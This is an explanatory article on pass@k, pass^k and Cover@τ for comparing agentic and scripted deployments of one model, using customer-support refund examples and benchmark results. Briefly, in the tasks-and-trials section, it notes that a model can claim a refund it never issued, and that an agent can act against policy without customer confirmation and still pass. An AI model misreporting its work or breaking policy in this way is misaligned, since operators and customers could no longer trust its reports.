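# Single-success and consistency metrics when comparing agentic and bounded configurations of one AI model

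## Two ways of deploying one model, and why repeated attempts matter

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text. Developers who want it to carry out a job, such as answering support requests or repairing software, surround it with software that supplies tools, which are functions for tasks such as looking up an order or sending a payment. They can let the model choose each step and decide when to stop, which makes the system an agent. Alternatively, they can write the order of the steps into ordinary code and call the model only at set points, where the job needs language or judgement. *Building effective agents*, a guide for developers from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, calls systems that follow such predefined code "workflows".

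The same model can work in either arrangement, and one way for a developer to choose is to try both on a set of test jobs. Each configuration tested is called an *arm*, a term from clinical trials, and has a fixed model, prompts, tools and control logic. In an *agentic arm*, the model decides which step or tool comes next and when to stop. In a *bounded arm*, code fixes the order of the steps and the model only completes the ones assigned to it. Because a language model can give different answers to the same job, the winner can depend on whether the developer counts success in at least one of several attempts, success in every attempt, or the average.

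### One refund, two arms

*trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) simulates a customer-support desk small enough to follow in full. It has seven tools, which fetch a customer record, look up an order, read the policy for an item, check eligibility, issue a refund, escalate the case and send a reply. The written procedure is to verify the customer, look up the order, read the policy, confirm eligibility before any refund, refund exactly the authorised amount or escalate, and then reply, stating only what the records support.

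Suppose a customer writes that a kettle arrived cracked and asks for a refund. In an agentic arm, the model receives this message along with the procedure and a description of each tool. It generates a tool call, perhaps to look up the order. The surrounding software executes the call and adds the result to the text, and the model uses everything so far to generate the next call. This repeats until the model writes a final reply. Nothing forces the model to follow the procedure. Mohammadi's desk will refund an order even if nobody has checked its eligibility, as a real payment system would. The same freedom lets the model ask the customer for a missing order number, or return to the order record after finding an unexpected clause in the policy.

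A bounded arm runs the procedure as a script. Mohammadi's desk includes a six-step script with a single branch, which works without a model and supplies runs known to be correct. It needs few changes to become a bounded arm. The model extracts only the name and order number from the customer's message. Code then verifies the customer, fetches the order and reads the policy. It might ask the model one narrow question, such as whether "arrived cracked" counts as damage under that policy. Code checks eligibility and either issues a refund or escalates the case. The model cannot skip the eligibility check because code controls the order of the steps. The model then writes the reply from the facts that code gives it.

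The script also cannot do anything its author did not foresee. *Behavioral Controllability of Agentic Models for Information Extraction* (2026) describes this weakness in a workflow that collects dataset names from research papers. If the model's first list is incomplete, or the evidence is outside the part of the paper that the script summarised, the script has no step for looking further. The agent in that study used the same model, prompts and document parser, so the limit came from the fixed order of actions, not the model.

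A clean comparison of the two deployments changes only what controls the workflow. *Deterministic vs. LLM-Controlled Orchestration for COBOL-to-Python Modernization* (Lwin and Kumar, 2026) reports such a comparison for translating old COBOL business programs into Python. Both arms used the same models, prompts, tools and source programs. They differed in whether code or the model determined which tools to use, in what order, when to retry and when to stop.

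### Designs in between

Most real systems fall between these ends. Anthropic describes routing, in which a model (or a simpler classifier) sorts each incoming message into a category, such as refund request, technical problem or general question, and code then follows a fixed sequence for that category. The model makes only one decision about the path. *LLM-as-Code* (Qi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the model a little more autonomy. The program can ask the model "which stage next?" and branch on the answer, or it can let the model choose every action inside a loop while code enforces the step limit and stopping checks. In *Engineering Robustness into Personal Agents with the AI Workflow Store* (2026), the degree of autonomy can vary by request, because a local agent can run a ready-made, vetted workflow, chain several together, or fall back on improvising.

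Most of the working systems that Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) examined for *Measuring Agents in Production* between April and November 2025 were towards the bounded end. Of the 20 teams they interviewed, 16 used structured workflows, and only one allowed unconstrained exploration, in a sealed-off test environment. One system for medical insurance approvals always looks up coverage, then reviews medical necessity, then searches for risks, but the model works freely within each stage. The teams said they deliberately gave up some capability to keep control.

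Intermediate designs complicate comparisons because two studies of "agent versus workflow" can differ greatly in how much control they shift from the workflow to the model. A result from comparing a router with a rigid script may not hold for a free-running agent compared with the same script.

### Tasks, trials and runs

The terms for repeated attempts are fairly settled. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calls a single test with defined inputs and success criteria a *task*, and one attempt at it a *trial*. For a refund task, the criteria might be that the agent verified the customer's identity, the refund went through and a confirmation was sent. The final state of the records determines whether the refund went through, since a model can write that it has refunded the money when it has not.

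Two trials count as attempts at the same task only if they start from the same state. τ-bench (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a widely used test of customer-service agents, meets this condition with a simulated shop. A second language model plays a customer, such as one who wants to return a water bottle and exchange two other items. Every trial of a task begins with the same database and the same instructions to the simulated customer. At the end, a program checks that the database matches the only correct final state and that the agent's replies contained the facts the customer needed. A *run* is one pass through the whole set of tasks, with one trial per task.

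Grading by the end state doesn't check the steps taken to reach it. Yao and colleagues note that an agent could return an item without the customer's explicit confirmation, against the shop's policy, and still pass. At the refund desk, Mohammadi found that 27 of 47 agent attempts that broke none of a checker's eight rules still departed from the prescribed order of tools. *Repeatability*, how consistently an arm reaches the same outcome over repeated trials of a task, is therefore separate from *trace reproducibility*, how consistently those trials follow the same steps. A bounded arm has a good deal of trace reproducibility by construction, but its outcomes can still vary because the model fills in some of the steps. If the model misreads the order number in one trial out of five, the script will carry out every later step on the wrong order.

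That one in five is an example of a *per-task success probability*, written *p*, which is the chance that a given arm succeeds in a single trial of a given task. Everything that follows depends on *p*. It varies with both the arm and the task. One arm may have *p* = 0.9 on a plain refund and 0.5 on a refund with a restocking fee, while another may have the reverse.

### Why trials of one task differ

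A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software normally picks one at random according to those probabilities. Developers can have the software always take the most likely token instead, but commercial services still give varying answers to the same prompt. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains that the number of requests a server processes together slightly changes the results of its arithmetic.

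In a single short answer, two attempts may differ by one harmless word, but over many steps the difference can grow. If the model words its first search differently, it gets back different results, and each later step builds on those. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) found that the first search query largely determined what an agent did afterward. *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency* (2026) makes the same point about small differences in what a tool returns, which can send two attempts in different directions even when the model always picks the likeliest next piece of text. Final scores can differ widely as a result. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on business software, one model scored 0.80 on an expense-reimbursement task in one attempt and 0.10 in another.

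Qi and colleagues use this to argue against letting the model control the workflow at all. If each control decision might be wrong, the chance that all of them are right shrinks as the job gets longer. For illustration, if each decision has a 98% chance of being right, six in a row will all be right about 89% of the time, and thirty about 55%. A better model slows this decline but doesn't end it, whereas a loop written in code always runs the required number of times.

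The arithmetic assumes that any mistake makes the whole attempt fail and that mistakes are independent. Neither is generally true of agents. When a lookup fails and returns an error message, a model that controls the next step can try again with another order number, while a script can do so only if its author wrote in a retry. So *p* depends on how often an arm recovers from wrong decisions as well as on how many decisions it makes, and the recovery rate has to be measured by experiment.

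### What an average hides

The usual summary of a test is the average success rate over all tasks, known as pass@1. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) objects that this number does not distinguish an agent that fails predictably on particular tasks from one that fails equally often but at random. In an invented example, two arms each try three refund tasks four times. In the third task, the customer asks about two orders in one message, and the bounded arm's script looks up only one.

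| Arm | Task | Trial 1 | Trial 2 | Trial 3 | Trial 4 | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agentic | Full-price refund | pass | pass | fail | pass | 3 of 4 |
| Agentic | Return window expired | pass | fail | pass | pass | 3 of 4 |
| Agentic | Two orders in one message | pass | fail | pass | fail | 2 of 4 |
| Bounded | Full-price refund | pass | pass | pass | pass | 4 of 4 |
| Bounded | Return window expired | pass | pass | pass | pass | 4 of 4 |
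| Bounded | Two orders in one message | fail | fail | fail | fail | 0 of 4 |

Both arms succeeded in 8 of 12 trials, so they have the same average success rate. The agentic arm solved all three tasks at least once but none every time, while the bounded arm solved two tasks every time and never solved the third. A developer who counts tasks with at least one success (the idea behind pass@k, where *k* is the number of trials) would prefer the agentic arm, three tasks to two. One who counts tasks that succeed in every trial (pass^k) would prefer the bounded arm, two to none. The failures also need different remedies, because the bounded arm's are confined to messages about two orders, while the agentic arm's could occur on any task. The bounded arm needs a few more lines of code to handle those messages, and until somebody writes them it can pass the messages to a person.

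If each column of trials is treated as one run, the agentic arm scores three out of three in its first run and one out of three in its second, while the bounded arm scores two out of three in each. A developer who tried each arm only once could therefore have judged either one better, depending on which run they saw.

Even four trials give only a rough estimate of *p*. An arm with *p* = 0.8 on some task will pass four independent trials in a row about 41% of the time, so the bounded arm's clean record on the plain refund doesn't prove that it never fails there, and "4 of 4" against "3 of 4" is very weak evidence of a difference. Comparing two arms therefore requires establishing which measure one of them is better on, and how certain that result is after a limited number of tasks and trials.

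### The common belief as a hypothesis

In the table, the agentic arm has wider reach and the bounded arm has steadier results. The numbers are made up, and the arithmetic would work just as well with the labels swapped, but many developers expect this pattern. Anthropic's guidance supports that expectation. It recommends workflows for "predictability and consistency" on well-defined tasks and agents for jobs that need flexibility, and it warns that an agent's errors can compound. Refunds have been used as an example for both approaches. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* lists refund approval among the jobs that suit an agent, because it involves exceptions and judgement. *Blueprint First, Model Second* (Qiu, Ye and colleagues, 2025), which favours fixed code, cites the instruction to check eligibility for a refund as one that a model may interpret differently each time.

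Stated as a hypothesis, the belief is that autonomy raises best-case success and lowers repeatability. Giving the model control should raise *p* above zero on tasks that the script cannot do, and lower it below one on tasks that the script always gets right. Either prediction could fail without the other. For example, an agentic arm that checks its own work and retries might be more repeatable than the script.

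Early evidence is mixed. *Automating Computational Reproducibility in Social Science* (2026) reports that Qwen3-Coder's average success rate on the simplest errors was 28.6 and 43.4 percentage points higher inside two agents than in a prompt-based procedure. That fits the first prediction, although an average success rate can rise without the model becoming able to solve any new task. The tightly controlled study by Lwin and Kumar fits the belief less well. With all three models tested, the model-controlled arm passed every test of a program in a larger share of trials than the fixed arm did, while the fixed arm was slightly more accurate in its worst trials.

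## Success at least once and success every time: pass@k and pass^k

The refund table counted tasks solved at least once and tasks solved every time, and both can be defined exactly using the per-task success probability *p*. If an arm makes *k* independent trials, each fails with probability 1 − *p*, so all of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore 1 − (1 − *p*)^k, which is pass@k for that task. The chance that every trial succeeds is *p*^k, which is pass^k (pronounced "pass hat k"). For a task set, each metric is averaged over the tasks.

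With a single trial, both measures equal *p*. As *k* grows, pass@k rises and pass^k falls, unless the arm always or never solves the task. For a task with *p* = 0.8, pass@3 is 99.2% and pass^3 is 51.2%, while pass@8 is almost exactly 100% and pass^8 is 16.8%.

### Estimating the measures from recorded trials

A tester observes only *c* successes in *n* trials and has to estimate from them, because *p* is unknown. One way to estimate pass^2 and pass@2 from four trials is to look at every possible pair. In the refund table, the agentic arm's four trials of the task with two orders went pass, fail, pass, fail. Both trials succeed in one of the six possible pairs (trials 1 and 3), so the estimate of pass^2 is 1/6, or 17%. Both fail in one pair (trials 2 and 4), so the other five pairs contain at least one success, and the estimate of pass@2 is 5/6, or 83%.

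The general formulas count groups of *k* trials in the same way. C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*.

| Measure | True value for one task | Estimate from *c* successes in *n* trials |
|---|---|---|
| pass@k | 1 − (1 − p)^k | 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k) |
| pass^k | p^k | C(c, k) / C(n, k) |

C(a, b) is zero when b is larger than a, so an arm with fewer than *k* successes gets an estimated pass^k of zero. This method needs at least *k* trials per task, so it cannot estimate pass^8 from three trials.

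These estimates are unbiased, meaning that they would average out to the true value if a tester repeated the whole experiment many times. Any *k* different trials from the record are independent, so the chance that all of them succeed is *p*^k. The average over all possible groups of *k* trials therefore also has an expected value of *p*^k. Overlap between the groups makes their results correlated, which affects the spread of the average but not its expected value. The same argument applied to groups of failures shows that the pass@k estimate is also unbiased.

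### From code generation to customer service

Pass@k comes from research on generating programs. Kulal and colleagues used it in 2019 for translating pseudocode into code. They generated *k* programs per problem and counted the problem as solved if any program passed its tests. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, used pass@k to evaluate Codex, an early code-writing model from OpenAI. They wrote 164 short programming problems, called HumanEval, with an average of 7.7 tests each. A program counted as correct only if it passed all the tests for its problem.

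Generating exactly *k* programs per problem gives a noisy score, so Chen and colleagues generated 200 and introduced the estimator above for *k* up to 100. Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one program each and 70.2% with 100. Much of this kind of gain can come from problems that the model almost never solves with one attempt. On one of their example problems, a single program had a 0.5% chance of being correct, so by the formula its pass@100 is 39%.

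Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k with τ-bench in 2024 because a customer-service agent has to handle similar requests correctly every time. They tested 12 models on 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. OpenAI's GPT-4o did best, with average success rates of 61.2% on retail tasks and 35.2% on airline tasks. Its pass^8 on retail tasks was just under 25%. The agent's model was set to favour the most likely next token, while the simulated customer's wording varied, so much of the inconsistency probably came from small changes in how the customer phrased requests.

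Models have improved greatly since then, but the gap between the two measures remains. *Claw-Eval* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave models 161 general office tasks, with three trials of each. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 80.8% of the tasks at least once and 70.8% every time. The later Claude Opus 4.8 scored higher on both measures, at 91.3% and 75.2%, but the gap between them grew from 10 to 16 percentage points.

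### Mistakes in the arithmetic

A common shortcut estimates pass^k as (c/n)^k, using the observed success rate in place of *p*. *Pass@k vs Pass^k* (2025), a blog post on agent reliability, presents this as the formula. In its example of 70 successes in 100 trials with *k* = 3, the shortcut gives 34.3% and the unbiased estimate is 33.9%. The difference is small enough to ignore here because *n* is much larger than *k*.

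The method used to estimate pass^k matters a great deal when the number of trials, *n*, is close to *k*. *AgentWorld* (Agarwal, Das and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of 8 successes in 10 trials with *k* = 8. Ten trials form 45 groups of eight, and only one consists entirely of successes, so the estimate of pass^8 is 1/45, or 2.2%. The shortcut of raising the success rate to the power *k* gives 0.8^8, or 16.8%.

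Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, explain what is wrong with the shortcut. It is equivalent to drawing *k* trials from the record with replacement, so one recorded success can be counted several times, although a repeated draw provides no new evidence that the arm would succeed again. Raising the observed success rate to a high power also magnifies good luck more than bad. If *p* is 0.8, 9 successes in 10 trials give a shortcut value of 43%, and 7 give 6%. The average of these values is 24%, well above the true 16.8%. Across all possible results of ten trials, the shortcut averages about 29%.

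For an arm with *p* = 0.8, the unbiased estimate averages 16.8%, but any single result can be far from that. Ten successes give 100%, nine give 20%, eight give 2.2%, and seven or fewer give zero. The arm will score zero about a third of the time and 100% about a tenth of the time. The standard deviation, a measure of the typical distance from the average, is about 30 percentage points for the unbiased estimate and 29 for the shortcut. So neither 2.2% nor 16.8% is a reliable estimate for one task. Agarwal and colleagues interpret the 2.2% as the chance that eight users in a row have a good experience, but ten trials are too few to establish that.

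Their own experiment shows the same sensitivity. They ran a customer-support agent 16 times on each combination of task and simulated customer personality. When the task was to check whether a payment qualified for a refund, the average success rate ranged from 0.88 to 0.94 across personalities, and pass^8 ranged from 0.23 to 0.50. Fourteen successes in 16 trials give a pass^8 of 0.23 and fifteen give 0.50, so one trial accounts for the whole difference.

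Unbiasedness is valuable because benchmarks average over many tasks. With a hundred tasks like the one above, the random errors largely cancel, and the standard deviation of the average falls to about 3 points. The shortcut's 12-point error remains because it shifts every task's estimate in the same direction.

For pass@k, the corresponding shortcut, 1 − (1 − c/n)^k, gives an underestimate. With one success in ten trials, the unbiased pass@5 is 50%, while the shortcut gives 41%. Chen and colleagues found that this gap does not fully close even when *n* is more than five times *k*. Because the gap shrinks as *n* grows, an arm can appear to improve merely because the tester ran it more often, so shortcut values are not comparable between arms with different numbers of trials.

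Another error is to calculate either metric from the benchmark average instead of calculating it for each task and then averaging. The result would be right if every task had the same *p*, but when tasks differ, this method gives a pass^k that is too low and a pass@k that is too high. GPT-4o's 61.2% in retail, raised to the eighth power, is 2%, but Yao and colleagues measured a pass^8 of nearly 25%, because the agent solved some tasks almost every time. Codex's 28.8% would imply a pass@100 of practically 100%, but it achieved 70.2%, because it couldn't solve some problems however many programs it wrote.

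Some evaluation code also counts each test as a separate trial. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) gives an example with two invented coding agents that each submit one program. The first program passes 4 of its 10 tests and the second passes 2 of 5. Counting tests as trials gives a pass@5 of 97.6% for the first agent and 100% for the second. Each agent actually made one attempt and failed, and the second scores higher only because its program faced fewer tests.

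### What the formulas assume

The formulas assume that trials of a given task are independent. Two trials of a hard task will both tend to fail, but *p* already accounts for that. Anything else that links trials, such as a tool that stops working for an afternoon, violates the assumption. Suppose an arm always succeeds on half of all days and has a 60% success rate on the rest, for an average of 80%. Two trials on randomly chosen separate days both succeed 64% of the time, and at least one succeeds 96% of the time. For two trials on the same day, the figures are 68% and 92%. Sharing good and bad days therefore raises pass^k and lowers pass@k compared with independent trials.

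Testers must also restore the starting state between trials. If one trial refunds the kettle and nobody resets the database, the next trial starts with the order already refunded. Ye and colleagues create a new, isolated environment for every trial and clear the simulated services' logs between trials.

The configuration has to stay the same too, including easily overlooked settings such as *temperature*, which controls how often a model picks less likely tokens. For one of the smaller models that Chen and colleagues tested, the best temperature was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100, because a higher temperature produces more varied programs and at least one is then more likely to work. A tester who tunes the temperature separately for each measure is reporting on two different arms.

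Attempts from different agents require a different estimator. *Pdb or Not to Be* (2026), a comparison of debugging interfaces, multiplies the agents' observed failure rates and subtracts the product from one. If one agent succeeded in 6 of 10 trials and another in 3 of 10, the estimated chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.4 × 0.7, or 72%. Using observed rates directly causes no bias here because each agent contributes only one attempt, so no recorded trial is counted twice.

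The formulas still describe the recorded trials when the attempts are not independent or the configuration changes. *Bank-World*, a test of agents on banking work, defines its pass^k score as the fraction of groups of *k* attempts in which every attempt succeeded (Rupawalla, 2026). Using that fraction to predict the results of *k* new attempts requires independence and a fixed configuration.

### Retries, selection and voting

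Retries break the independence assumption when the model can see its earlier failure. Suppose *p* is 0.5 on the first attempt. Two independent trials have a 75% chance of at least one success. If an error message from the first attempt raises the chance of success on the second to 0.8, the chance of at least one success is 90%. If the model repeats its original misreading and the second chance falls to 0.2, the overall chance is 60%. The first-attempt success rate alone is not enough to calculate either figure. Such a sequence also gives no value for pass^k, because the system retries only after failing.

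The solution is to treat the whole sequence of attempts as one trial of an arm that includes a retry loop. That arm has its own *p*, which a tester can measure by restarting the loop from a clean state. This matters when comparing agentic and bounded arms, because an agent that notices a failed lookup and tries again is still in the same trial. Yao and colleagues excluded methods in which an agent reflects on a failed attempt and starts over, reasoning that a real agent gets one chance to serve the customer.

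Pass@k also assumes that something can recognise a success. Chen and colleagues describe it as picking the best of *k* samples with an oracle that already knows the tests. They compared this with choosing a sample without the tests, using a version of Codex further trained on correct, self-contained functions. A single sample per problem solved 37.7% of the problems, and at least one of 100 samples was correct for 77.5%. Choosing the one of those 100 with the highest average probability per token under the model solved 44.5%, or only 57% of the problems for which a correct sample existed. Choosing by total probability instead could do slightly worse than choosing at random. A developer who quotes pass@100 for a system that has to choose without the tests will greatly overstate its performance.

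Majority voting runs *k* trials and returns the most common answer, so a single success is usually not enough. With five trials and only two possible answers, voting turns a *p* of 0.6 into a 68% chance of being right, but turns a *p* of 0.4 into 32%. For the same two values of *p*, pass@5 is 99% and 92%, and pass^5 is 8% and 1%. Voting raises accuracy on tasks the configuration usually gets right and lowers it on tasks it usually gets wrong, while pass@k rises with every extra trial on both. If the wrong answers differ from one another, the correct answer can win with less than half the votes.

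### The choice of k and of the pass mark

The difference between two systems can grow, vanish or reverse as *k* increases. Rupawalla tested four models on 25 single-turn tasks, in which the agent receives one assignment, and 25 multi-turn tasks, in which a simulated bank employee supplies information and changes instructions. Each model attempted every task eight times. The table shows some of the pass^k results in percent.

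| Model and task type | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 4 | k = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, multi-turn | 44.0 | 29.6 | 15.5 | 8.0 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, multi-turn | 42.5 | 36.3 | 28.6 | 20.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, single-turn | 42.0 | 32.7 | 27.2 | 24.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon, single-turn | 38.5 | 24.4 | 12.9 | 0.0 |

On multi-turn tasks, Opus leads slightly at *k* = 1 and Sol leads from *k* = 2 onward, because Sol's successes are concentrated in fewer tasks. On single-turn tasks, the gap between Opus and Gemini grows from 3.5 points to 24 at *k* = 8. The last column is the least certain. With eight attempts, pass^8 is the share of tasks with no failures, and each of the 25 tasks accounts for 4 points. Sol's 12-point lead over Opus is therefore a difference of three tasks.

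Pass@k can also hide a difference when *k* is large. Milletarì and Kundu compared Qwen-3.8-27b before and after additional training on business tasks. The training raised its average success rate by 4 to 15 points in each of five business settings. Over all settings, the difference was no longer statistically significant on pass@5, and the two versions were almost indistinguishable on pass@20. The trained version still had a higher estimated pass^k. The training had mostly made the model more dependable on tasks it could already solve sometimes.

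Both measures require each trial to be scored as a pass or a failure, but many benchmarks give partial credit. Rupawalla counts an attempt as a full pass only if it meets every scored requirement. Opus had a higher full-pass rate than Gemini on single-turn tasks (42.0% to 38.5%), but Gemini had a higher average score when partial credit was included (0.513 to 0.438). Gemini earned partial credit on 28 attempts and Opus on 4.

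Ye and colleagues score each attempt from 0 to 1 and set the pass mark at 0.75. Completing the task provides 80% of the score and recovering from injected tool errors provides 20%, but any forbidden action reduces the whole score to zero. Their main experiment injected no errors, so every attempt without a forbidden action received the full 20% for recovery and could pass with a completion score of about 0.69. The choice of pass mark matters most when attempts score near it. An arm that scores 0.78 in all three trials passes every time at a mark of 0.75 and never at 0.80. An arm that scores 0.60, 0.95 and 0.95 passes two trials out of three at either mark.

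To test how much their choice of pass mark mattered, Ye and colleagues recalculated the results with pass marks from 0.60 to 0.90 and compared each ranking of the models by pass^3 with the original one. They used Kendall's correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree on every pair of models and falls as more pairs swap places. The correlation was 0.89 at a pass mark of 0.70 and 0.93 at 0.80, but dropped to 0.80 at 0.60 and to 0.74 at 0.90, where roughly one pair in eight changed order. Changing the weight on task completion had a similar effect, because it moved borderline attempts across a fixed pass mark.

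The rankings were fairly stable near 0.75, but this is limited evidence that a comparison of two arms built on the same model would be stable too. The models in *Claw-Eval* ranged from 5.5% to 70.4% on pass^3 over the general and dialogue tasks. A small change in the pass mark cannot reorder systems that far apart, but it could easily reorder two arms that differ by a few points. Testers who use graded scores can guard against this by fixing the pass mark before they see any results and repeating the comparison at several nearby marks.

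## When the two measures rank arms differently

On a single task, pass@k and pass^k always rank two arms the same way. The chance of at least one success in *k* trials, 1 − (1 − *p*)^k, rises with *p*, and so does the chance that all *k* trials succeed, *p*^k. An arm with *p* = 0.8 therefore beats an arm with *p* = 0.7 on both measures for any *k*. The same holds for a whole task set if one arm has the higher *p* on every task, because every term in its averages is larger.

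A reversal, in which one arm leads on pass@k and the other on pass^k, can happen only if each arm is better on at least one task. Even then it may not happen, because an arm that is much better on 99 tasks and slightly worse on one will normally lead on both measures. Whether a reversal occurs depends on how each arm's successes are distributed over the tasks, and for *k* = 2 short algebra gives the exact condition.

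### The trade-off with two trials

For one task, pass@2 is 1 − (1 − *p*)², which multiplies out to 2*p* − *p*², and pass^2 is *p*². Their sum is 2*p* and their difference is 2*p*(1 − *p*). Averaging over the task set gives two identities:

- pass@2 + pass^2 = 2 × pass@1
- pass@2 − pass^2 = 2 × the average of *p*(1 − *p*)

By the first identity, two arms with the same pass@1 also have the same sum of pass@2 and pass^2, so an arm that leads on pass@2 trails by the same amount on pass^2. If the success rates in the refund table were the true probabilities, the agentic arm would have a pass@2 of 87.5% and a pass^2 of 45.8%, while the bounded arm would have 66.7% on both. The agentic arm would therefore lead by 20.8 points on pass@2 and trail by 20.8 points on pass^2.

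If an arm solves a task with probability *p*, the chance that two trials of the task have different outcomes is 2*p*(1 − *p*). This is zero when the arm always or never solves the task and reaches its maximum of one half at *p* = 0.5. Across tasks, pass@2 equals pass@1 plus the average of *p*(1 − *p*), and pass^2 equals pass@1 minus the same amount. Two arms therefore rank in opposite orders on pass@2 and pass^2 exactly when they differ more in the average of *p*(1 − *p*) than in pass@1.

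Both identities also hold for the unbiased estimates, so a reader who has two of the three scores can work out the third. On Rupawalla's multi-turn banking tasks, the published scores imply a pass@2 of 58.4% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 48.7% for GPT-6.1 Sol. Opus was about 10 points ahead on pass@2 but 7 points behind on pass^2.

Milletarì and Kundu divide the variance of trial outcomes into a part within tasks, which is the average of *p*(1 − *p*), and a part between tasks, which is the variance of *p*. For an arm with a pass@1 of *m*, the two parts add up to *m*(1 − *m*). So if two arms have the same pass@1, the one with steadier results on each task must have more uneven results across tasks.

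### More than two trials

For larger *k*, the reasoning relies on pass@k being concave in *p* and pass^k being convex. As *p* rises, equal increases in *p* therefore add less and less to pass@k and more and more to pass^k. Raising *p* from 0 to 0.1 on a task adds 34.4 points to its pass@4 and 0.01 points to its pass^4. Raising *p* from 0.9 to 1 adds 0.01 points to pass@4 and 34.4 to pass^4.

Suppose a developer changes an arm so that *p* falls by 0.1 on one task and rises by 0.1 on another where it was already higher. Pass@1 stays the same, but for every *k* above 1, pass@k falls and pass^k rises. Repeating such changes eventually produces an arm that always solves some tasks and never solves the rest, so its pass@k and pass^k both equal its pass@1. An arm with the same *p* on every task has the highest pass@k and the lowest pass^k possible for its average. With a pass@1 of 70%, pass@4 can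 be anywhere from 70% to 99.2%, and pass^4 from 24.0% to 70%.

*Impossibility of Distribution-Free Predictive Inference for Individual Treatment Effects* (2026) sets out the general conditions, though for a different purpose. If one arm's distribution of *p* has *second-order stochastic dominance* over another's, its average is at least as high for every concave function that never falls as *p* rises, including every pass@k. The *monotone convex order* gives the same guarantee for convex functions that never fall as *p* rises, including every pass^k. One arm can lead in the first ordering and its rival in the second only if they have the same pass@1, because pass@1 is linear in *p* and therefore both concave and convex. When pass@1 differs, the two measures can still rank the arms differently at particular values of *k*.

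The exact trade-off between the two measures holds only at *k* = 2. With three or more trials, one arm can lead on both measures even when the two arms have the same average success rate. Suppose one arm has *p* = 0.9 on 20 tasks and 0.4 on 80, and a second arm has *p* = 0.6 on 80 tasks and 0.1 on 20. Both have a pass@1 of 50%, a pass@2 of 71% and a pass^2 of 29%. At *k* = 8, the first arm leads by 98.7% to 91.3% on pass@8 and by 8.7% to 1.3% on pass^8. It leads on pass@8 because none of its tasks are as hard for it as the second arm's worst 20, and on pass^8 because it has some tasks easy enough to pass eight times in a row. As *k* grows, pass@k depends more on the tasks where an arm is weakest, and pass^k on the tasks where it is strongest.

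### An example with 100 tasks

This invented example illustrates the usual picture of an agentic and a bounded arm. The agentic arm has *p* = 0.70 on each of 100 tasks. The bounded arm has *p* = 0.98 on the 65 tasks its script fits and *p* = 0 on the other 35. The table gives the results in percent.

| k | pass@k, agentic | pass@k, bounded | pass^k, agentic | pass^k, bounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
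| 1 | 70.0 | 63.7 | 70.0 | 63.7 |
| 2 | 91.0 | 65.0 | 49.0 | 62.4 |
| 3 | 97.3 | 65.0 | 34.3 | 61.2 |
| 4 | 99.2 | 65.0 | 24.0 | 60.0 |
| 8 | 100.0 | 65.0 | 5.8 | 55.3 |

The agentic arm is 6.3 points ahead with one trial. With two, it is 26 points ahead on pass@2 but 13 points behind on pass^2. The condition from the identities explains this reversal. The average of *p*(1 − *p*) is 0.21 for the agentic arm and about 0.013 for the bounded arm. That gap of nearly 20 points is much larger than the 6.3-point gap in average *p*.

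The bounded arm's scores hardly move as *k* rises, because retrying doesn't help with the 35 tasks outside the script and the arm rarely fails the other 65. The ranking changes almost entirely because the agentic arm's scores change.

A developer could change which arm leads by extending the script to fit more tasks. With 51 or fewer, the agentic arm leads on both pass@2 and pass^2. From 52 to 91, the two measures disagree, with the agentic arm ahead on pass@2 and the bounded arm ahead on pass^2. Within that range, the bounded arm takes the lead on pass@1 at 72. With 92 or more, the bounded arm leads on both pass@2 and pass^2.

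The assumption that the agentic arm has the same *p* on every task matters just as much. For an average of 70%, it produces the widest possible gap between the two measures, and real agents find some tasks much easier than others. If *p* were 0.95 on half of the tasks and 0.45 on the other half, pass@4 would be 95.4% and pass^4 would be 42.8%. The bounded arm would still lead on pass^4, but by 17 points instead of 36. If the agentic arm always solved 70 tasks and never solved the other 30, it would score 70% on both measures and beat the bounded arm for every *k*. Its pass@1 is 70% in all three cases, so the average success rate alone cannot show whether the ranking reverses.

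### Cover@τ

*Beyond Pass@k* defines Cover@τ as the share of tasks that an arm solves with probability at least *τ*. Plotting Cover@τ against *τ* shows the whole distribution of the arm's success rates across tasks. The curve starts at 100% when *τ* is 0 and never rises as *τ* increases. Its height shows the share of tasks the arm can solve at least occasionally when *τ* is low, and the share it solves dependably when *τ* is high.

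In the 100-task example, the agentic arm's curve stays at 100% until *τ* = 0.70 and then drops to zero. The bounded arm's curve drops to 65% as soon as *τ* is above 0 and stays there until *τ* = 0.98. The agentic arm is therefore 35 points higher between 0 and 0.70, where the curves cross, and the bounded arm is 65 points higher from there to 0.98.

Pass@k and pass^k are both weighted averages of the height of this curve. To see why, consider one task. The slope of 1 − (1 − *p*)^k is *k*(1 − *p*)^(k−1), so the task's pass@k is the area under that slope from 0 up to its *p*. In other words, the task collects the weight at every level *τ* that its *p* reaches. Averaging over tasks replaces "this task reaches *τ*" with the share of tasks that reach it, which is Cover@τ. The same steps work for *p*^k, whose slope is *k* *p*^(k−1):

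- pass@k = the integral from 0 to 1 of *k*(1 − *τ*)^(k−1) × Cover@τ
- pass^k = the integral from 0 to 1 of *k* *τ*^(k−1) × Cover@τ

For *k* = 1 both weights are constant, so pass@1 is the area under the curve. In the example, the agentic arm's advantage below the crossing has an area of 0.245, and the bounded arm's advantage above it has an area of 0.182. The difference is the agentic arm's 6.3-point lead on pass@1. For larger *k* the weights shift toward opposite ends of the curve. Pass@8 puts 83% of its weight on values of *τ* below 0.2, and pass^8 puts 83% on values above 0.8. The two measures can therefore disagree because they depend on almost entirely different parts of the same curve.

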